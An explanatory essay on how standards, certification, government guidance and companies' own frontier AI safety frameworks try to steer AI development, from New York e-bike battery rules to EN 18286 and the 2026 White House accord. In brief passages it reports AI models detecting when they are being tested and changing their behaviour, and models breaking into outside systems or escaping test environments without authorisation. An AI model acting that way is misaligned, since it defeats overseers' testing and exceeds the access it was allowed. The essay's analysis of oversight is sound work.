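# Industry standards, certification and government guidance as ways to correct the course of AI development

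## How outside rules can correct what AI developers do

Industry standards, certification and government guidance let people outside a company influence how it works and what it sells. A standards body publishes requirements, an auditor or laboratory checks whether a company meets them, and a public agency recommends good practice. Manufacturers have been subject to such tools for more than a century. The American safety organisation UL published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903. The use of these tools in artificial intelligence (AI) is recent and now extends to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

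Standards, certification and government guidance are meant to correct a developer's course. Someone outside the company states what it should aim for, someone notices when its conduct departs from that aim, and the company changes its conduct. Whether this works depends on how explicit the aim is and whether anyone can make the developer respond.

### The three functions of a control system

Scholars of regulation usually describe this process with a model from Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin's *The Government of Risk* (2001). According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), the book compares nine British regimes for risks from dangerous dogs to radon gas in homes. It divides the control of each risk into three functions: setting a standard, gathering information and modifying behaviour.

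The legal scholar Colin Scott, in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, explains how goals, monitoring and correction connect in regulation. A monitoring mechanism compares what is happening with the goal, and a gap between the two triggers action to close it. This is a feedback loop, like a thermostat that measures a room's temperature and switches on the heating when the room is colder than the set temperature.

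One organisation seldom runs the whole loop. Scott notes that American regulatory agencies often do, but that in most rich countries legislatures write the rules, a mixture of departments, agencies and private bodies monitors compliance, and only courts can impose formal penalties. A loop can therefore fail even when every participant does its job, because the people who find a problem may have no power to act on it.

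### An example: battery fires in New York

According to *New York City enacts new e-bike rules* (Charalambous, 2023), fires in e-bikes and similar devices caused 147 injuries and six deaths in the city in 2022. The next year the city banned selling, leasing or distributing these devices unless they were certified to a UL standard. The law names UL 2849 for the electrical systems of e-bikes, UL 2272 for those of e-scooters and similar devices, and UL 2271 for batteries, according to ULSE's *Deaths from NYC e-bike fires fell to one in 2025*.

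Information comes from inspections of factories and shops. At the factory, according to UL (2023), a field engineer checks records and the calibration of test instruments, inspects randomly chosen finished products, and issues a written notice for any nonconformity, meaning a requirement that the product or factory fails to meet. In New York City, a fire department task force inspected nearly 600 e-bike shops in 2024, according to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *FDNY reports significant reduction in lithium-ion battery fire fatalities* (2025). New York City Council's *Strengthened Regulations Now Allow City to Shut Down Repeat Violators* reports that later laws raised the maximum penalty to $2,000 per device type and let the city close shops that kept breaking the rules.

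The loop fails if any of these parts is missing. Hoverboards went on sale before anyone had written a dedicated standard for their electrical systems. According to In Compliance's *CPSC Issues Notice on Hoverboards*, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) received 52 reports of hoverboard fires between December 2015 and mid-February 2016, and UL published the first version of its standard, UL 2272, only that February. CPSC then announced it would treat hoverboards that failed the applicable standards as defective. In July, ten firms recalled about 501,000 hoverboards, according to CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016).

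E-bikes had a safety standard, but no consequence for ignoring it. Compliance with UL 2849, whose current edition dated from June 2022, was voluntary, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to write to more than 2,000 manufacturers and importers of e-bikes, scooters and similar devices, warning of possible enforcement.

Missing information is the easiest failure to overlook. A shopkeeper cannot tell a sound battery from a dangerous one by looking at it, and without factory visits a certificate would describe only the sample the manufacturer chose to send. The New York law also missed uncertified batteries already in people's homes, because it applied at the point of sale. By 2025 the city was seeking the power to confiscate them, Streetsblog NYC's *The Ire This Time* (2025) reported. The problem is old. Scott observes in *Organizational Variety in Regulatory Governance* that early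 English rules, such as the thirteenth-century laws on the price and quality of bread, came with little thought for monitoring or enforcement.

Deaths from lithium-ion battery fires in New York fell from 18 in 2023 to six in 2024, according to the city's fire department, the FDNY (2025), and then to one in 2025. ULSE, which publishes the standards, credits them for the decline. The total number of fires rose from 268 to 277 in 2024, but Audacy's *Lithium-ion battery deaths in NYC drop 67% in 2024* (2025) explains that more of them happened outdoors, while fires inside buildings fell from 178 to 144. The fire department also ran a $1 million advertising campaign about safe charging. According to Streetsblog NYC, most of the batteries bought in 2020 and 2021 began to wear out in 2023, so some of the later improvement may have come from those batteries going out of use. Certification probably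 helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

### Standards, guidance and certificates

A standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, as New York's law did for UL 2849. Government guidance is advice from a public body and creates no legal duty by itself. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

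Guidance and regulation play different parts in the loop of setting goals, checking behaviour and imposing consequences. Hood and Scott (2000), in *Regulating Government in a ‘Managerial’ Age*, give a test for regulation that was written for the oversight of public bodies but also applies to companies. To count as a regulator, an overseer must try to shape another organisation's behaviour, stand at arm's length from it and hold an official mandate to scrutinise it. An agency that only publishes advice usually has no such mandate over the firms that read it, so it sets a goal and leaves the checking and consequences to others. Sometimes the law fills that gap. *A Meta-Regulatory Turn*, by Scott, gives the example of an EU directive that treats a trader as misleading customers if it signs up to a code of conduct and then breaks the code's firm commitments. The directive sets no minimum content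 for such codes.

Conformity assessment means checking whether an organisation, product or person meets stated requirements. Practitioners classify it by the checker's relation to the seller. A battery maker that tests its own batteries carries out first-party assessment. A delivery company that inspects a supplier's batteries before ordering them carries out second-party assessment, because it is a customer with its own interest in the result. Third-party assessment comes from an organisation independent of both seller and buyer.

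Certification is a third party's written statement that an applicant meets stated requirements. A certification body audits the applicant and issues the certificate. Some writers use the word more loosely. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) include self-certification, in which a company vouches for itself. They point out the conflict of interest but suggest that audits and legal liability can sometimes limit it.

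Accreditation is official recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. Certification bodies need this outside check because other people rely on their decisions. UL (2015) tells building inspectors in its own promotional material that they depend on its mark when deciding whether to permit the installation of a product. Inspectors do not repeat the laboratory's tests, so one careless certification body can mislead everyone who relies on its mark.

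### Why careful developers need someone to vouch for them

The main economic argument for certification starts from the fact that developers know far more about their AI systems than buyers, users or governments do. Cihon and colleagues divide the resulting problems into selection (identifying a good supplier) and monitoring (checking whether the chosen supplier keeps its promises).

They also distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Credence attributes show up only over many observations. A single job applicant cannot tell whether a hiring system is biased, but an organisation that collects thousands of its decisions can. Potemkin attributes cannot be observed from outside at all, because they concern how the developer made the product. For example, only someone with inside access can find out whether a company tested a model thoroughly before release.

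AI developers have less incentive to make their systems trustworthy when buyers cannot tell which systems are. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons" (slang for bad used cars). If buyers cannot tell trustworthy systems from imitations with the same marketing, they discount every seller's claims equally. A firm that pays for safety staff and for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make its own system misbehave) then cannot charge more for the result. Investors seem to have the same problem. In a small 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, cited in the paper, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

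Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that simply asking developers to publish what they know hurts careful firms most. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, while a rival that says little avoids this risk. Outsiders also have no way to verify the disclosures.

A credible certificate would change these incentives, because developers would get credit for meeting the criteria and risk exposure for missing them. For this to work, Cihon and colleagues say that assessors should gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's paperwork, that they should reassess regularly, and that failure should hurt the applicant's reputation or sales. The paper also describes two ways a scheme can fail. In *symbol-substance decoupling*, a company is certified without meeting the criteria, so the certificate gives false information.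 In *means-ends decoupling*, the company meets the criteria, but the standard is flawed because meeting it does not achieve the scheme's purpose.

The argument also depends on an audience willing to pay for safety, and the battery case suggests that such an audience can easily be lacking. A courier who buys a cheap battery bears only part of the risk, and the upstairs neighbours, who have no say in the purchase, bear the rest. Some of the harms that AI systems could cause would likewise fall on people who are not buying anything, and better information for buyers does little for them. A legal requirement has an advantage in such cases. Cihon and colleagues report that mandatory schemes achieve higher compliance, although research sometimes finds voluntary ones more cost-effective.

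### Procedures, finished systems and the direction of research

A rule for AI developers can address their procedures, the properties of a finished system, or the direction of research, meaning which capabilities developers try to build. On UL's factory visits, the engineer checks procedures by looking at records and calibration, and checks properties by examining a sample. The visits do not address the direction of research, such as whether the industry should fund work on lithium-ion cells or on a less flammable chemistry.

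Rules about procedures appeal to regulators who know less than the firms they oversee. The OECD's *Risk and Regulatory Policy* calls this approach management-based regulation. The regulator gets firms to develop their own internal procedures and monitoring, and so uses what they know about their own risks. In AI, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 applies this approach to a company's management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for pursuing an aim. Frontier AI frameworks, in which frontier developers publish how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, are also largely about procedure.

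A company can follow every required procedure and still release a harmful product. New procedures can also protect the organisation that adopts them. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied British agencies that faced public alarm over sex offenders released from prison. Police and probation services adopted written checklists for assessing the risk, and many of the officials interviewed said the checklists also gave them a defence if an offender reoffended. Hood and Rothstein distinguish such changes, which can leave an organisation's core values as they were, from changes in the values themselves. An AI developer could likewise adopt an elaborate risk process without reconsidering anything it plans to build.

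Rules about finished systems come closer to what the public cares about. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists several, including a technical specification for measuring how well a system classifies data and a standard that sets testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. But tests before release examine a model in controlled conditions, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues stress that the harm or benefit depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what oversight. They add that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

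Drafters have to choose how precise to make a rule. A UK government paper contrasts rules-based regulation, which tells firms in advance exactly what they may do, with goals-based regulation, which sets an outcome and lets firms choose the method. Both are open to evasion and error. Scott remarks that companies show considerable ingenuity in bending precise demands to their own interests. What a drafter can put into a rule may also be a poor match for the outcome the public wants.

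Most standards, certificates and guidance documents cover procedures and finished systems, and few address the direction of AI research. Cihon and colleagues list products, processes, individuals and organisations as the things one can certify, but not research agendas. In the framework that Agarwal and Nene describe, the closest thing to a rule about direction is the EU AI Act's ban on certain systems, such as social scoring by governments. A ban may discourage research that leads toward the forbidden product, but it does not set an alternative direction. An auditor who relies on most existing standards and guidance can confirm that a developer tested a new model as promised, but has no criterion for judging whether the developer should have trained it.

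Goals also become outdated as products change. The first version of UL 2272 covered self-balancing scooters, and by 2019 the standard covered personal e-mobility devices in general. AI products change much faster, so in AI the procedure for revising a goal matters as much as who wrote it.

| Instrument | Who writes the goal | Who checks | What follows a breach | How the goal is revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
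| Voluntary standard | A standards body, through expert committees | Nobody by default; the company, a customer or a third party may choose to | Nothing, unless a law or contract demands compliance | The standards body publishes a new edition |
| Certification | Usually a standards body; sometimes the certifier | A certification body, ideally with accreditation | A demand for correction, then refusal or loss of the certificate | The certifier adopts a new edition of the standard or rewrites its own criteria |
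| Government guidance | A public agency | Usually nobody outside the company | No penalty under the guidance itself | The agency issues a new version |

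## How international and European AI standards are written

Two committees write most of the formal standards for AI. The international one, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The European one is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye.

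Both committees work by consensus. In standards work, this means that no important group maintains a serious objection and the committee has tried to reconcile the views it heard, even if not everyone agrees.

European committees can adopt an international standard in full, and the European Commission prefers this where the international text fits EU law. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, did not fit the EU AI Act, because the two define risk differently and give the management system different purposes. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286, for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems. It is the first standard to come through the European process in support of the Act.

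### From request to publication

At ISO and IEC, a national body usually proposes a new standard, and the member countries vote on whether to start work. When the EU wants a standard to support a law, the Commission sends a formal request instead. It sent CEN and CENELEC the first AI request in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed. The work covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the original deadline as April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and they also missed the August deadline that the Commission set when it updated the request in June 2025.

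Experts draft the text in a working group. The group that wrote EN 18286 also handles risk management and conformity assessment. Its leader represents Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms. According to the European Commission, seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21 and do not vote or take part in drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

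Each country also has a national committee that discusses the drafts and decides the country's comments and vote. An expert can argue for a clause in the working group, but the countries vote on whether the finished draft passes.

The draft then goes out for public enquiry. National bodies circulate it, collect comments from anyone interested, and submit their country's position. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 dates from October 2025, and the Greek national body put the text on its website as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), where "pr" marks a draft. Normally the committee revises the draft in response to comments, and the members then formally vote on it. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026 and announced its publication on 30 July, more than three years after the Commission's request. Their members must then adopt a European standard unchanged as a national standard.

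The Commission reviews the text of a European standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a published standard benefit from the presumption of conformity only once it has been cited.

The Official Journal has cited EN 18286, though sources differ on this. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, identifies the act as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and dates its effect to 14 October 2026. European Parliament Research likewise lists one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published that month. Some of the confusion comes from old catalogue entries, such as the one in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which is labelled "Not Harmonized" and shows the position in June. The word "harmonised" also causes confusion. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) used it in July, before the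 citation. That was correct, because a European standard counts as harmonised if it was written at the Commission's request to support a law, whether or not the Official Journal has cited it.

The last stage is revision. Standards bodies normally review a standard every few years and then confirm it, amend it or withdraw it.

### What EN 18286 requires of a provider

EN 18286 is mainly for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Article 17 of the AI Act requires these providers to have a quality management system. In the October 2025 draft of the standard, "quality" means compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers. The standard therefore describes how a company needs to be organised to meet a goal set by the law.

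Under that draft, a provider works out which legal requirements apply to it and writes a strategy for meeting them. Its management adopts a quality policy, assigns responsibilities and makes sure staff are competent. More than half of the main requirements cover the AI system's life cycle, including design, testing, data management, suppliers and later changes. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor it, report serious incidents and deal with nonconformities. The draft defines corrective action as removing the cause of a nonconformity so that it doesn't happen again, which amounts to a feedback loop inside the company. A medical device maker probably already has a quality management system and can add these requirements to it instead of building a second one.

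The draft also has an annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights a system might affect. The annex is "informative", meaning it gives advice but adds no requirements.

The companion standards, which are late, are meant to cover how accurate, robust or secure the system itself should be. The most important is probably prEN 18228, on risk management. The draft of EN 18286 referred readers to an annex of prEN 18228 for more on the scope and strength of fundamental rights, when prEN 18228 was only a working draft. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (February 2026) reported that work on the standards had sped up considerably since December. A technical report explaining how they fit together was nearly ready for public enquiry. But in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, all the requested standards except EN 18286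 were still in development. A provider can now follow a cited standard for managing its compliance, but there is not yet one for meeting the risk, data and accuracy requirements.

These standards are also not aimed at the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. By October 2026 the Commission had requested no standards for those models and instead referred their developers to a code of practice.

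### The decision to skip the formal vote

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025, after both deadlines had passed, and adopted what they called exceptional measures to publish the standards by the end of 2026. The *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". A draft that did well at public enquiry could also be published without a formal vote. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the first was published.

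Normally, a country that supports a draft but has reservations can see what the committee did about them before the formal vote on the final text. Without that vote, the country has to judge the enquiry draft as it stands. If it approves the draft but lists ten faults, all ten can end up in the published standard, and the Commission may cite that version before JTC 21 has corrected them.

Several members of the technical committee objected. They warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's note *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The note adds that the fast-tracked drafts concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which consensus has been hardest to reach.

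CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that it had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. The working groups would still see each draft, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a few people would write the standards in private. It answers the complaint about consensus less well, because an open enquiry lets people raise objections but doesn't require anyone to resolve them before publication.

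Still, members can stop a bad draft by rejecting it at the enquiry stage, and waiting for a better one also causes problems. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were missing. An imperfect first edition may be better than none, as long as the revision follows.

It is too early to say whether the shortcut worked. EN 18286 may not have used it, since iTeh Standards' catalogue lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. None of the other requested standards had appeared by October, less than three months before the boards' target date.

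### Who takes part, and who pays

Anyone with relevant expertise can in principle apply to join a standards committee through a national standards body, but someone has to pay for the expert's time over several years. For people from companies, that is usually the employer.

The EU pays for some of the others. On average it gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, though these sums cover their work on all standards, not only AI. An EU fellowship programme, StandICT.eu, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), its entry for EN 18286, lists one of the programme's fellows as a convenor, the person who leads a working group. The Commission has also given CEN and CENELEC grants to develop the AI standards.

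Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate the writing of the standards. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests on the committees.

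The Commission's main evidence against the charge of domination is a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

This figure is hard to interpret because an independent expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore wanted consultants to name their clients. Outsiders can't check this themselves, because the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission says it has no official statistics. Under the code of conduct, participants also may not reveal who said what, or whom the speaker works for, without permission.

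A headcount of participants would not measure their influence. A company can pay someone to attend every drafting meeting, while the Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part make it hard for civil society groups to contribute. Still, some of these groups have substantial roles in JTC 21. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, ANEC has experts in every working group, and the small-business association leads the group responsible for EN 18286.

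The Commission also defends the companies' presence, on the grounds that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work, many of whom work in industry, and that companies are the main users of the resulting specifications. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems.

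That is a good argument for letting companies take part, but not for hiding their names. The committee would lose little expertise by publishing a list of its members' employers. In a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) instead justified the secrecy by citing data protection and copyright. It later told the Ombudsman that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. Standards bodies sell their standards, so they have an interest in controlling the text.

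The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission takes this to apply only once a standard has been cited in the Official Journal, which excludes drafts and minutes. On that reading, the text of EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October 2026, and the Commission has to disclose it on request. In April 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the same public interest could extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

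Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The decision concerns the Commission's supervision and does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21.

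### Can a committee decide how much bias is acceptable?

The makeup of the committee matters most where technical knowledge doesn't settle the answer. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to choose among 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 people in A and 20 in B meet the requirements of the job. A system that selects exactly those people has an error rate of zero for both groups, but it selects 50% of A and only 20% of B. To select 35% of each group, it would have to reject 15 qualified people from A and accept 15 unqualified people from B.

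Engineers can measure both the errors and the selection rates, and a standard can make sure everyone measures them the same way. But measurement can't settle which difference counts as unfair or how large it may be. That depends partly on why fewer people in B qualify and on who should bear the burden of correcting this, and engineers have no special authority on either point.

Standards committees have arguably always made value judgements. When they decide how much abuse an e-bike battery must survive, they weigh the price of the battery against the risk of a fire. I think the comparison with AI standards is limited, because everyone agrees that fires are bad, while people who fully understand a hiring system can still disagree about what would make it fair.

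The Commission's review criteria make the committee's position more difficult, because a harmonised standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. For example, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for harmful biases in their data and reduce them, without specifying how much bias may remain. JTC 21 would be interpreting the Act if it set a limit in the standard, but letting each provider set its own would allow the arbitrary choices that the standard is supposed to prevent.

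Critics of the system want other institutions to make some of the decisions now left to standards bodies. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that laws should be substantive enough to leave standards bodies little to interpret, and that defining ethical values and fundamental rights is outside those bodies' role. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, says JTC 21's standards focus on procedure and documentation. It proposes that the Commission write its own "common specifications" for the safety and rights questions the standards miss, and that a new benchmarking institute take up the questions JTC 21 avoids or answers badly.

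The committee should probably define the measurements, and an elected legislature, or an authority answerable to one, should set the limits. The AI Act allows the Commission to issue common specifications, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Unless one of the unfinished standards contains a limit, each provider will decide for itself how much bias is acceptable, and an auditor will be able to check little more than whether the provider measured the bias properly and recorded its reasons.

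## Safety rules that AI companies set for themselves

The European standards leave out general-purpose models. For these models, the most specific rules about when to add safeguards or stop are in the developers' own frontier AI frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the limits they had set.

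### How a frontier AI framework works

Under a safety framework, a company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for it, and commits in advance to a response if a model has it. The response may be extra safeguards, a delayed release or a halt to development.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical capability if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice (someone with basic training in a relevant field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If the baseline were updated with each new chatbot, a model could look harmless because it was only slightly more dangerous than the one before it.

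OpenAI tests for this with automated question sets and then with slower work by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. It has not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient at that level, so the framework requires it to halt development until it has.

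OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the system crossed the High threshold and applied the safeguards as a precaution. One program screened conversations for biological content, and a slower model then examined the relevant ones and could block an answer.

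Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty two months earlier. In one of its tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and writing a good plan is much easier than acquiring a weapon. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. In both cases the threshold was explicit, but the test could not show whether the model had crossed it, so the outcome depended on how cautious the company chose to be.

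Developers also come closest to stating their direction in advance in these documents. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement describes AI that can do AI research without people. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. An outsider can see from these two statements that OpenAI is trying to build something close to what its own framework treats as grounds for halting.

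The framework sets conditions for continuing to pursue that goal but does not address whether OpenAI should pursue it. OpenAI decides whether it has met those conditions. Some laws now require a company to follow the framework it has published, but the company still chooses the thresholds.

### How well companies have kept their word

The best evidence on voluntary promises concerns an earlier, simpler set of eight commitments, drawn up with the Biden White House, which sixteen companies agreed to in 2023 and 2024. They included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly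 disclosed.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the sixteen companies averaged just over 50%. They did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company protects its weights. The company may still protect them, since it has some reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. But the lack of public evidence is a weakness of the promise as well as of the study, because a company gets no credit for keeping a promise if outsiders cannot tell that it did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

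The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, independent experts judged eight developers on 35 indicators, including their frameworks, their handling of current harms and their plans for controlling much more capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five some form of D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades reflect what the experts think a company ought to do, so a developer could receive a low grade even if it kept all its own promises.

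xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but missed the May deadline and published it in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Neither company faced a penalty for being late, because the Seoul commitments don't include any.

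### When a company rewrites its own rules

A developer that finds its framework inconvenient does not have to break it, because it can revise it.

Some revisions have made frameworks stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research. It cited new research on how models manipulate people and the danger a model can pose before anyone outside the company has access to it.

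OpenAI's April 2025 revision partly loosened its framework. It dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, which OpenAI said it would handle through its usage rules and other policies. The revision also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

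Anthropic made the largest retreat. Its original policy committed it to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to make it safe. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic justified the change by saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become less interested in regulating, and that some of the higher safeguards were close to impossible for one company to achieve. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

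The same revision added requirements for Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some circumstances, to obtain an outside review of them. Outsiders therefore get more information than before, but a weaker promise about what Anthropic will do with it.

The stricter revisions mostly added risks to watch or moved a check earlier, which constrains a company relatively little until a model crosses a risk threshold. The looser ones weakened the promise that is hardest to keep, to hold back while others go ahead, and both companies cited competitors as the reason. Three or four examples are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic may well be right that a careful company's pause might not make the world safer if a careless one takes the lead. But in that case a company's own framework cannot be relied on to stop it when stopping would mean falling behind, and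 the remedy has to be a rule that also covers its competitors.

Companies still sometimes hold back. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The next day Altman said that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

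On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the six companies to a common set of commitments. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the operative text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

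1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
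4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord's wording about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

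On paper, the accord sets up most of a feedback loop. Someone monitors the models, someone else checks the monitoring, and the results reach people with the authority to act. The weak part is the goal, because apart from the line about hacking, the accord lists subjects to monitor without defining a dangerous level of capability or a result that would stop a release. The auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a company with undemanding controls could still get a clean report.

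The September text also had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Part of the accord | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
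|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

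An outsider can check at least some of these, such as whether a company has announced a roadmap by December 31. But the companies can hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment to a board meeting is even weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

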